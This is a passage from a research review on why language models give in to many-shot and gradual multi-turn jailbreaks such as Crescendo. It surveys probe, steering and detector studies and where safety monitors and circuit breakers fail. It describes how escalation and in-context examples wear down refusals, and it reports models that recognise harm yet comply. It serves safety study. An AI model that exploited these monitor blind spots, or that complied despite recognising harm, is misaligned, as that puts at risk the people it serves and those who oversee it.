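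Claude 2.0 refused after five examples and complied after 256 of the same kind, so the extra examples made the prompt more obviously harmful but the model less likely to refuse. Anthropic's warning restored refusal in nearly every case, with all 205 harmful examples still in the prompt. A general inability to recognise harmful material therefore cannot explain why the model complied. It had what it needed to refuse, but the examples kept that from having its usual effect.

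### Two readings

On one reading, the model detects that the question is harmful but still continues the pattern of answering. Predicting text means continuing patterns, and refusal training adds an opposing tendency. With enough examples, the tendency to continue the pattern outweighs the tendency to refuse. The model's assessment of the question could stay the same while losing its influence on the answer.

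The other reading is that the examples change which character the model portrays. A model trained on a huge range of writing can produce many voices, and safety training makes a careful assistant the most likely one. A prompt in which "the assistant" answers hundreds of harmful questions is evidence that this transcript features a different assistant, so the model writes what that assistant would say. Ackerman and Panickssery nearly combine the two readings when they write that in-context learning overrides safety training and the model "responds as if it were the 'fake' assistant".

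Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the second reading into a formula. They treat the model as weighing up whether a certain persona applies, with each example counting as evidence:

log odds of the persona = b + γ · n^δ

Here b is the starting log odds, which is negative for a persona that training has suppressed. The factor γ is the weight of the evidence, and δ lies between 0 and 1, so later examples add less than earlier ones. Behaviour changes slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. For example, with invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the persona has a probability of 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36.

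Bigelow and colleagues tested this on three small models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, with yes/no questions about personas such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The answer that fitted the persona was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so the model could not succeed by repeating one word. The formula's predictions for Llama correlated with its behaviour at 0.98. When the researchers pushed Llama towards a persona by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, it needed fewer examples to adopt that persona.

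The formula fits well, but that doesn't settle which reading is right. The same formula worked when the examples taught the model to label financial news with the words "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped around, a task that involves no persona. It describes how evidence for a pattern builds up, whether or not the pattern is a persona.

Changing the labels on the examples is a better test. If the model is working out which assistant it is, an invented answer should count for more when it carries the assistant's own label. Ackerman and Panickssery found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where replacing the genuine labels with made-up ones, without any retraining, stopped almost all the jailbreaks on three of four test sets. However, they suspect that the model was too small to parse the new labels. Anthropic found that changing the labels for Claude 2.0 changed the intercept but left the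 slope about the same, which favours plain pattern-learning as the explanation.

Anthropic also found that examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to answer questions about deception. If the examples had changed the model's whole character, it would presumably have helped with both topics, so this result is evidence against such a change. Under other conditions, though, examples did lead to compliance on new topics, and a narrower change of character could explain both results.

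A third possibility is that the examples change how the model assesses the question itself. Chen and colleagues tracked the internal activations for a fixed harmful question as they raised the number of examples from 1 to 16. In two small models, the activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones. The researchers argue that the examples act like a brief round of harmful fine-tuning that lasts only while the model reads the prompt. Their derivation assumes that the examples have the same effect as a training step, so it can't establish that they do. It also averages over the examples, so it doesn't explain why more of them should push the model further.

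The drift still challenges the idea that the model's recognition of harm stays intact. But models normally refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so the two regions could equally well separate prompts the model is about to refuse from prompts it is about to answer. To tell which, a researcher would have to measure the model's assessment of harm separately from its readiness to refuse.

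## What changes inside the model as the conversation escalates?

To separate a model's assessment of harm from its readiness to refuse, researchers have to look inside it before and while it answers. A language model turns each token it reads into a list of numbers, which each layer revises before passing it on. These lists, called internal representations or activations, carry information about the token and the text before it. In Llama-3-8B, each list contains 4,096 numbers.

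Researchers usually read a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property such as harmfulness. They collect activations from text already labelled harmful or harmless and train the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but it might not affect whether the model refuses or complies.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, is the closest look at an escalation jailbreak with this method. It uses probes to follow Crescendo on two versions of Llama-3-8B. Russinovich and Salem, who co-wrote the paper, also helped invent the attack.

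### Circuit breakers

One version was Meta's ordinary chat model. The other had an extra defence called circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. Refusal training teaches a model what to write in response to a harmful request, whereas circuit breakers disrupt the activations the model would need to write a harmful answer.

To build them, a developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy on harmful prompts and answers, with this penalty:

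penalty = max(0, cos(original activations, new activations))

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pushes the penalty towards zero, so on harmful text the new activations no longer resemble the ones that produced the harmful answer. A second penalty keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values. When the defence works, the model may be unable to write coherently. In five examples from Bullwinkel and colleagues, the defended model politely refused four direct requests and answered the other with gibberish.

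In the paper that introduced the defence, single-turn attacks of kinds not used in its training succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful tasks, with up to ten turns and ten retries per attempt. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the defended one.

The two papers used different tasks and judges, but that can hardly explain a gap of 50 points. Circuit breakers offered little protection against Crescendo, though the exact amount is less certain because the samples were small. The researchers planned 20 attempts per task, but most of the rates for individual tasks are not multiples of 5%, so the scorer apparently rated fewer than 20. With the defence, the success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% on one task but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% on another.

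### The same answer after more history

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the results from their automated scorers did not always match their definition of a successful attack. So for the closer analysis, they carried out five attacks by hand on the defended model and used those conversations with both versions of the model.

They took the final harmful answer from each conversation and kept its wording fixed. They first gave the model that answer with only the last user message before it, then added earlier turns one at a time until the whole conversation was in the context. In the neighbour case, the fixed text would be the threatening letter. The model would first read it after only the request for a much stronger version, and finally after the entire exchange about noise. Since the letter never changes, any change in the model's activations on the letter must come from the text before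 it.

For each amount of history, the researchers calculated:

h(k) = answer tokens that the probe labels harmful, given the last k turns / all answer tokens

They trained one probe for each model on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn prompts with their answers, taken from the data used to build the circuit breakers. The probes were 99.7% accurate on the original model and 99.9% on the defended one, measured on tokens held back from training.

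In both models, h(k) tended to fall as the history grew. The drop was usually sharpest when the researchers added the first earlier turn. One conversation did not show this sharp drop, perhaps because its topic was unlike the harmful examples in the probe's training data. With the full conversation present, the activations for the harmful answer were closer to those for harmless text than to those for harmful text. When the researchers replaced the history with the direct request and kept the same answer, the harmful share rose considerably in every case.

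Researchers suggest that Crescendo works because no single message contains explicit harm. At each turn, the model's activations stay in a region typical of harmless text, so it complies. By the end, the context contains everything the model needs to write the harmful answer, but the model still represents that answer as harmless.

### Does it matter who wrote the earlier answers?

Two further experiments tested whether the model's own answers were responsible. In one, Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single user message, so nothing marked the earlier answers as the model's own. The harmful share hardly changed, and the attack still worked on the defended model in four of the five cases. The model refused only in the conversation that had been the exception before.

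This is impractical as an attack because the attacker would have to write the assistant's answers, but it is evidence against part of what the original Crescendo paper suggested, that models give special weight to text they wrote themselves. In these five conversations, the content of the earlier text mattered, apparently regardless of who was labeled as its author. This is also relevant to whether the model's knowledge is fragmented.

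In the other experiment, the researchers left the conversation in place but prevented the final answer from drawing on the model's earlier answers. The harmful share rose in some conversations and changed much less in others. So the model's earlier answers sometimes helped make the final answer look harmless, while in other conversations the user's messages seem to have been enough.

Earlier answers may still affect the final response indirectly even when they are hidden from it. Each user message comes after some of those answers, so its activations can already contain information from them. A small change from hiding the answers therefore doesn't prove that they were irrelevant.

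### What the probes may have measured

The study covers only five conversations, all of them successful attacks. Without failed attacks for comparison, it can't show whether a harmless reading distinguishes conversations in which the model complies from those in which it refuses.

The result on the defended model is also less surprising than it looks, and less informative than the result on the original model. Circuit breakers move the activations for harmful text away from their usual position, and the probe learned to detect harm from the same data. An attack that gets past the defence presumably did not cause this shift, so the probe is likely to classify the resulting answer as harmless.

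The probe may have partly learned to detect an openly harmful request just before the answer, rather than harm itself, because the harmful answers in its training data came straight after single harmful prompts. This would explain why restoring the direct request raised the harmful share so reliably, and the probe's high accuracy doesn't rule it out. The researchers also seem to have split their data at random by token, so parts of the same answer could appear in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier.

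Length is another possible explanation. Adding earlier turns changes the conversation's content but also makes it longer, and the probe was trained only on single exchanges. To test this, researchers could put the same harmful answer after an equally long conversation about a harmless topic such as gardening. If the harmful share fell just as much, the gradual escalation would not be the reason.

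Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how far their probes capture how the model itself represents harm. They argue that the difference between single-turn and multi-turn activations still matters for defence. They are right, because a safeguard trained to detect harm in single prompts can miss it in a conversation, whether or not the model represents that conversation as harmful.

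### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) provides evidence for this in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that chat software inserts between the request and the answer. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last formatting token, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Removing the formatting tokens lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, which suggests that much of the refusal forms at those tokens.

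From these groups, Zhao and colleagues calculated two directions:

v(harm) = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

v(refusal) = average for refused requests − average for accepted requests

The first vector comes from the end of the request and the second from just before the answer. On Llama 2, the cosine between them was about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations as it runs. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a word models use to refuse. Adding the harm direction began to flip the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".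 If both directions represented the same thing, they should have pushed the answer the same way. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing the activations changed the model's judgement.

They then looked at successful single-turn jailbreaks. Some added a computer-tuned string to the request, some put the request inside a fixed template, and others rephrased it persuasively in ordinary language. The table shows how often the activations at the end of the prompt were still closer to those for harmful requests.

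| Model | Tuned string | Template | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, or it can change how the model represents the request. Persuasion changed the representation in Llama 2 more than half the time. Escalation also uses ordinary language and avoids stating the harmful aim, so it may be more like persuasion than like a tuned string. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test conversations.

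Their result also makes the Microsoft study harder to interpret. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the activations of the answer itself, when the model is already complying, so part of what their probe labelled harmless could be a sign of compliance.

### Does the signal of harm grow or shrink?

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) extended this approach to conversations. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against Crescendo and two other automated attacks, one that uses a network of related characters and one that follows a plan drawn up in advance. They calculated harm directions from 100 harmful goals, each matched with a harmless goal on the same topic, and tested the directions on 100 other goals.

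Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC generally rose as the conversations went on, especially for Crescendo and the attack that uses characters. It was usually highest when the model read the full history, and fell when the researchers removed the earlier turns. This suggests that the model's activations contain more information about harm late in an escalation, when the model is about to comply.

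That seems to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues, but they trained their probes on single-turn text. The strongest directions in the later study came from the final turns of conversations and often differed from the single-turn ones. A single-turn probe could therefore miss a clear sign of harm in a conversation. The directions for different attacks also had only low to moderate similarity to each other, so there may be no single direction that marks harm in every conversation.

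The studies' results also differ on the effect of putting the conversation into one message. This made almost no difference in Microsoft's study but generally weakened the signal in Husieva and Alvarez's. The results could both be correct, because Microsoft's team measured how much of a fixed answer looked harmful, while Husieva and Alvarez measured how well the user's messages separated harmful goals from harmless ones.

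Husieva and Alvarez go further and conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. Their evidence is too weak for that. They acknowledge that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly. If so, almost any classifier would identify those messages more easily. They also used the difference between successful and failed attacks as a stand-in for refusal, but that difference could reflect other things. The paper is also inconsistent about where the signal appears. Its abstract places the signal at the end-of-turn marker, but in its methods the harm directions come from the token just before the marker. According to Zhao and colleagues, those two tokens carry different information.

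The study's main limitation is that it involved no steering, so it doesn't show that the model represents harm in a way that could lead it to refuse. Still, the study makes it considerably less likely that the model has no internal sign of the harm, which is the simplest interpretation of the Microsoft result.

### Does attention to the early turns fade?

A third explanation is that the start of the conversation loses influence. A model combines information from earlier tokens through attention, which gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

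weight of token i = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

If one token in the developer's safety instructions scores 5 points higher than every other token, it gets about 60% of the attention weight among 100 others, 13% among 1,000, and 1.5% among 10,000. An instruction could therefore lose influence as the conversation grows, even though it remains fully visible. A long context need not have this effect, because real models calculate many sets of weights at once and can learn to give important tokens very high scores.

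*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* offers indirect evidence from a detector for harmful requests. The detector pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, which indicates how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. It then checks whether this gradient resembles the one that harmful requests usually produce.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the detector separated human-written multi-turn attacks from real conversations with an AUROC of 0.81 when it scored each user message alone and used the highest score, but only 0.74 when it scored all the messages together. The researchers attribute the drop to dilution, in which harmless text obscures a small harmful signal. For successful Crescendo attacks, the AUROC was 0.50 (chance) when the detector scored messages one at a time and 0.32 when it scored them together, so in the second case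 it usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations.

On Qwen2.5-7B, however, scoring the messages together worked slightly better (0.59 against 0.56), which doesn't fit the dilution account. The detector also had no access to the model's answers, so it would have missed both drafts of the letter in the neighbour case. A weaker detector score also does not show that the model paid less attention to anything.

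Fading attention is a poor explanation for Crescendo in particular. The successful attacks in that study averaged about three user messages, so there was little text for an instruction to get lost in. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment, the harmful share tended to keep falling as they restored older turns, so those turns were still affecting the model, by making the answer look more harmless.

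This explanation is more plausible for many-shot prompts, which can be thousands of times longer than a short request. Chen and colleagues found that an added refusal worked far better at the end of such a prompt than at the start. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to measure attention on the safety instructions during successful and failed attacks, then increase it and see whether refusals return.

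### The shape of a conversation

Another approach treats each message as a point in space and follows the path that the conversation takes. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, did this for 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four models, about 70% of which succeeded. They tried to predict success from geometric features of the path, such as its directness:

directness = distance from first to last message / total distance travelled

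A value near 1 means that the conversation headed straight for its destination, and a low value means that it wandered.

The predictions were almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.991, but mostly because failed attacks were longer. They ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared conversations over the same six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The predictions were already better than chance after two turns, when those of a safety classifier that read the content were not.

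The remaining signal is modest. About 30% of the attacks predicted to succeed did, compared with 22% of all attacks in that sample. Every conversation was an attack, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the signal can distinguish attackers from ordinary users. The points also came from separate text-analysis tools rather than the target models' activations, so they show how the text changed but not what changed inside the model.

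A similar idea does work on activations. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents, which are models that act through software tools, on harmful tasks assembled from individually acceptable requests. Its monitor measured how far the activations had moved since the start of the conversation:

drift at turn t = (activations at turn t − activations at the start) · u

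Here u is a fixed direction associated with risk, and the dot product counts only movement along that direction. The monitor detected the assembled tasks almost perfectly. If that result holds up, the trajectory is clearly detectable inside the model even when each request looks acceptable. The result doesn't show that the model itself compares its present state with its state at the start, as the monitor does.

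Length had a large effect in Ozmen and Majumdar's work, and it may also have affected the results of the probe studies. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equal lengths. Doing so would have helped show what the extra turns did in the Microsoft experiment.

### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. In it, Google DeepMind tested whether probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, could detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The multi-turn attacks in these tests began innocently and became explicitly malicious.

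| Probe | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Highest running average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Selected design | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% |

The averaging probe missed almost two-thirds of the escalating attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn examples. The second probe used the highest value of a running average and caught nearly all the attacks, but also flagged most harmless conversations about security. The selected design looked for the most suspicious short stretch of text and struck a better balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

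Gemini's activations contained usable information about harm in most of these conversations, but the averaging probe lost much of it. Some of the apparent fading of a signal inside a model may therefore come from how researchers summarise the activations. However, these attacks ended in openly malicious requests, so they were probably easier to detect than an attack like the neighbour case. Kramár and colleagues were building a monitor and did not investigate why the model complies.

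Another problem with probes seems to grow with model size. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true answers from false ones in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the assistant makes mystical claims about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

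By the end, the probe rated false answers to questions on that topic as true and true answers as false. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%. When the researchers had the model argue both sides of whether it was conscious, the probe's readings changed back and forth as it switched roles. They suspect that the model was adapting to a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed.

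Lampinen and colleagues did not test harmful requests. If representations of harm behave the same way, a harmless reading late in an escalation could mean that the model now treats the request as acceptable within its current role. It could also mean that the direction no longer tracks harm. A probe trained on short prompts can't distinguish these possibilities.

The reversal was strong in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat weaker at 12 billion and almost absent at 4 billion, so results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues proposed extending their work to reasoning models, where a concern about the direction of the conversation could appear in the written reasoning and then affect the answer. A probe that reads only the user's message or the final answer would miss that reasoning.

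## Does the model recognise the harm when asked to look back over the conversation?

Probes suggest that a model's activations carry information about harm during an escalation, but they don't show whether the model can use it. A more direct test is whether anyone, including the model, can identify the harm from the transcript. Researchers test this in three ways, which are easy to confuse because all the results are described as "recognising" harm.

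Researchers can give the transcript to a separate detector. If the detector finds the harm, the transcript contained enough evidence, but the attacked model may still have been unable to recognise it. Researchers can also ask the attacked model. If it identifies the harm in the text it responded to, it is able to recognise it, though perhaps only when someone raises the question. A third method is to look, without asking, for signs of recognition in what the model writes while it is complying. Such signs are the hardest result to attribute to a failure to recognise the harm, because the model recognised it and helped anyway.

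In the neighbour case, a detector might flag the conversation at turn 4. The model might answer yes if asked whether the letter was a threat. Or it might remark unprompted that the letter could frighten the neighbour, and then write it.

### What a separate detector can find

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the security company Zscaler that classifies whole conversations. The detector converts each message into a numerical summary, then compares the summaries and looks back at individual words where necessary. Its input ends at the latest user message and contains slightly less than the answering model reads before replying, because the detector cuts each message to 256 tokens and keeps only the last 24 messages.

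The researchers trained it on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. They also gave the test conversations to general-purpose language models.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
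| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |

Most of these transcripts evidently contain enough information for a detector with a few hundred million parameters to identify the attack. But the detector had an advantage over Claude because it had learned from nearly 100,000 labelled examples. In both its training and test sets, the harmless conversations also came largely from the same public collections and the attacks came from others, so it may partly have learned to recognise the style of each collection. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates and added harmless conversations built to resemble attacks, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

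The 92.1% detection rate comes from a test set that mixes many kinds of attack, not just escalation jailbreaks. In the training set, under a third of the jailbreaks fall into the two categories that involve escalation. A simpler version of the detector, which averaged the message summaries and ignored their order, still caught 75.6%, so much of the evidence must lie in individual messages and less in how the conversation develops.

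In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama gave harmful help far more often after an escalation than when asked directly. Here it was given the whole conversation and three separate prompts to look for harm. One positive answer was enough to count as detection, but it still missed more than half the jailbreaks. Llama may therefore fail to refuse in some cases because it doesn't recognise the attack. The two experiments used different conversations, so they can't show how often this happens.

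Even this low false alarm rate would make most alarms false if jailbreaks were rare in use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a jailbreak. Out of 100,000 conversations, the trained detector would catch 92 of the 100 jailbreaks and wrongly flag about 2,800 harmless conversations, so only one alarm in 31 would be real. In the test set, where 42% of conversations were jailbreaks, nearly 96% of alarms were real.

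In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a different approach that requires no training. Their system prompts a language model to rate the latest message, judge the conversation as a whole, and assess whether the previous answer could contribute to harm. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B against two automated multi-turn attacks, TEMPEST and X-Teaming, in which several models plan the attack together. The defence reduced the attacks' success rates from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%.

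The system refused only 18% of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 29% of those on Llama at the first turn, because the first message usually looked innocent. It caught nearly all of them within three turns, as evidence of an attack built up.

If the attacked model also performed these checks, the result is evidence about its own ability to recognise harm. The separate timings for Qwen and Llama suggest that it did, but don't confirm it. Other experiments more clearly test the attacked model itself.

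### Asking the model that complied

In 2023, Phute and colleagues proposed self-examination, in which a language model checks whether a finished answer is harmful. In 2024, Yuqi Zhang and colleagues proposed intention analysis, in which the model identifies what the user is trying to achieve before it responds. Both methods assume that a model can recognise harm that it would otherwise overlook or ignore.

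Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, compared the two methods on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using seven single-prompt jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded 57% to 74% of the time with no defence, 23% to 49% with intention analysis, and 7% to 29% with self-examination. (A success here was any answer without a stock refusal phrase, which is a crude measure.)

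Harm is easier to recognise in self-examination because the harmful answer is already written. A model that judges its own answer harmful afterwards may not have been able to tell beforehand that it would be. The method also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test from 75% to 59%, perhaps because the model rejected some of its own harmless answers.

A cleaner comparison gives the model the same jailbreak prompt twice, once to respond to and once to judge whether the request is harmful. Ding and colleagues did this in their study of small models, and *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) repeated it on seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Almost all of the seven recognised many more harmful requests than they resisted.

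| Model | Attack | Labelled harmful | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | DeepInception | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ReNeLLM | 84% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | ReNeLLM | 100% | 21% |

Both attacks place the harmful request inside an innocent-looking task. Each comparison used the same weights and jailbreak prompt, but different instructions around the prompt. The instructions probably matter because the disguise is meant to get the model to carry out the task, and a model that only has to classify the prompt never starts the task.

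The comparison had no harmless prompts, so a model that labelled everything as harmful would have scored 100%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing harmful prompts with similar harmless ones:

detection score = ½ × (share of harmful prompts labelled harmful + share of harmless prompts labelled harmless)

A model that always answers "harmful" scores only 0.5. To stop models from refusing to classify a request, the same study supplies the opening words of the reply, so that the model has to give a verdict. Otherwise a refusal to discuss the request could be mistaken for a failure to understand it.

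The question itself may also suggest the answer, because asking whether a request is harmful directs the model's attention to harm, which nobody did while it was answering. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) used more open questions, such as what the model had been thinking about, to test whether models were aware of a jailbreak. If a model mentions the harm in response to a question like that, the idea is less likely to have come from the question.

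Further results from the SDGO study show that failure to recognise harm explains only some of the harmful answers. Across four jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 34% of prompts, and in 21% of all cases it did so after correctly labelling the request as harmful. The figures for Qwen2.5 7B were 81% and 62%. If both figures cover the same prompts, Llama recognised the harm in about three-fifths of its failures and Qwen in about three-quarters, and both missed it in the rest even when asked.

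Llama also gave safe answers to 15% of the prompts while labelling the request harmless. So a model's verdict can be either more or less cautious than its behaviour. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate internal directions.

### The same test in a conversation

All these experiments used single prompts. To test whether a model recognises harm during an escalation jailbreak, a researcher could pause a successful attack before each answer and ask a copy of the model, with the full conversation in view, whether the next answer was likely to cause harm. The original conversation would continue without the question, so asking couldn't change the outcome. The experiment would also need innocent conversations of the same length that become just as detailed, for comparison. No published study seems to have done this with harmful requests.

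Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, used almost the same design for a harmless task. Seven models each wrote research proposals that had to follow fixed rules. Over six turns, the user kept asking the model to make its proposal more novel or more rigorous, or to add another component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the rules in a separate copy of the conversation, so its answers never appeared in the main one.

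The models restated the rules with an average accuracy of 97.3% but often failed to follow them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the final proposal stretched or broke at least one rule in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the rate ranged from 42.1% to 98.7% across models.

In 91% of the cases where Opus found a problem despite a correct restatement, it judged that the proposal had stretched a rule rather than broken it. But human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in response to a single message. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the increase, since the models could recite the rules just before they submitted a proposal that broke one.

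But reciting a rule is different from noticing that you have broken it. Kruthof asked the models what the rules were but didn't ask whether their proposals complied. A model in the neighbour case could state that it mustn't write threats without recognising that its latest draft is a threat.

Kruthof also had the models pause after turns 2 and 4 to reflect on the original brief. This reduced failures for some models but not others, so reminding a model of the rules doesn't reliably make it follow them.

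### Noticing without being asked

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer sometimes recognise harm without being asked to. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this in responses to 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak attempts. One model judged whether each final answer was harmful, and another judged whether the reasoning had explicitly identified the risk.

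In Mao and colleagues' main analysis, the model had identified the risk in its reasoning in nearly 80% of the cases that ended in a harmful answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%. They call this "self-jailbreak", because the model first recognises the harm and then reasons its way to answering.

In 57% of DeepSeek-R1's self-jailbreaks, the model decided that a warning would be enough and answered anyway. In another 41%, it persuaded itself that the request was innocent, for instance because the user might be a student. The remaining 2% involved confused logic. The cases with an innocent interpretation are ambiguous, because the model may no longer have judged the request harmful by the time it answered. When it added a warning, it clearly still recognised the harm when it answered. These figures imply that this happened in slightly over half of DeepSeek-R1's harmful answers.

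Young saw something similar in multi-turn attacks, where models produced harmful content with extensive disclaimers. He suggests that safety training has taught models to signal awareness of harm instead of refusing. He gives no count, but his observation is valuable because it comes from conversations, while Mao and colleagues used single prompts.

Some of this recognition may be a habit. A model trained to consider safety might mention risks before answering almost any sensitive question, in which case a mention in its reasoning would be weak evidence that it had detected harm in a particular request. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure how often the same models mention risks when the request is harmless.

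*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) says that reading a model's written reasoning is useful for safety only if it reflects how the model reached its decision. The model could write a warning just because warnings usually appear at that point in a text, without the warning affecting whether it complies.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as recognition. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) labels a sentence as safety-aware only if the model recognises the harm and uses that recognition to avoid helping. This definition would exclude the self-jailbreaks with warnings, in which the model notices the harm and carries on. It is useful for training safer models but unsuitable for studying a gap between recognition and action.

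*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, scores recognition and refusal separately. It uses "informed compliance" for an answer that acknowledges the harm and helps anyway, and "blind refusal" for a refusal that shows no sign of understanding the harm. An ordinary safety score would count a blind refusal as a success, even though the model might have refused for an irrelevant reason.

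These labels can only describe what the model wrote. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) similarly distinguishes harmful answers that acknowledge the harm from those that don't, and cautions that this distinction doesn't show what the model recognised internally.

In an escalation, it would help to know when recognising the harm stops affecting the model's answer. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels every sentence of a model's reasoning with one of 16 categories, which offers a way to look for that point. In one example, a small model moves from neutral deliberation to acknowledging a safety concern and then to working out the harmful answer. In the study, some models abandon their safety constraints gradually, while others switch abruptly. Applying the same labels to a whole session could show at which turn a concern first appears and how the model responds to it.

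### Does longer reasoning help?

If a model often fails to consider harm until someone asks, giving it time to reason might lead it to consider harm without being asked. Young's results seem to support this. TEMPEST succeeded on 97% of tasks against Kimi K2, a very large model from Moonshot AI, and on 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. The attacker also had to send the reasoning version more than twice as many messages.

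The judging errors in Young's study are far too small to explain a drop of 55 points, but reasoning may not have caused all of it. Young argues that the comparison isolates reasoning because the two models have the same architecture, size and training data. But they are separate releases, and teaching a model to reason at length normally takes further training, which could also have changed when it refuses.

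Even if reasoning did cause the drop, the success rates don't show that it worked by helping the model recognise harm. Someone would have to read the reasoning from the failed attacks and check whether the model had identified the harmful aim. The reasoning from the attacks that still succeeded would be equally informative, since Mao and colleagues' results suggest that it might often contain a warning the model then ignored.

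Evidence from other models is mixed on whether reasoning helps them resist attacks. Conley and Chang found that multi-turn attacks on Grok succeeded about half as often with reasoning switched on. Young cites a much smaller difference for DeepSeek-R1, where attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time against the reasoning model and 39.1% against a version without reasoning. He also cites an attack that targets the visible reasoning and reduced refusals from 98% to below 2%. His explanation is that reasoning helps against general attacks but gives attackers something extra to exploit if they design the attack for it. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing studies with different models and methods.

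### Getting the model to act on what it recognises

Developers can try to close the gap by training a model to act on its own judgement. SDGO, the method in Ding and colleagues' second study, bases the reward on the model's own verdicts. The model answers a request, then labels both the request and its answer as harmful or safe. If it labels the request harmful, a safe answer scores +1 and a harmful answer scores −1. These scores are halved if it labels the request safe. A relevance check stops the model from earning rewards with safe but off-topic answers.

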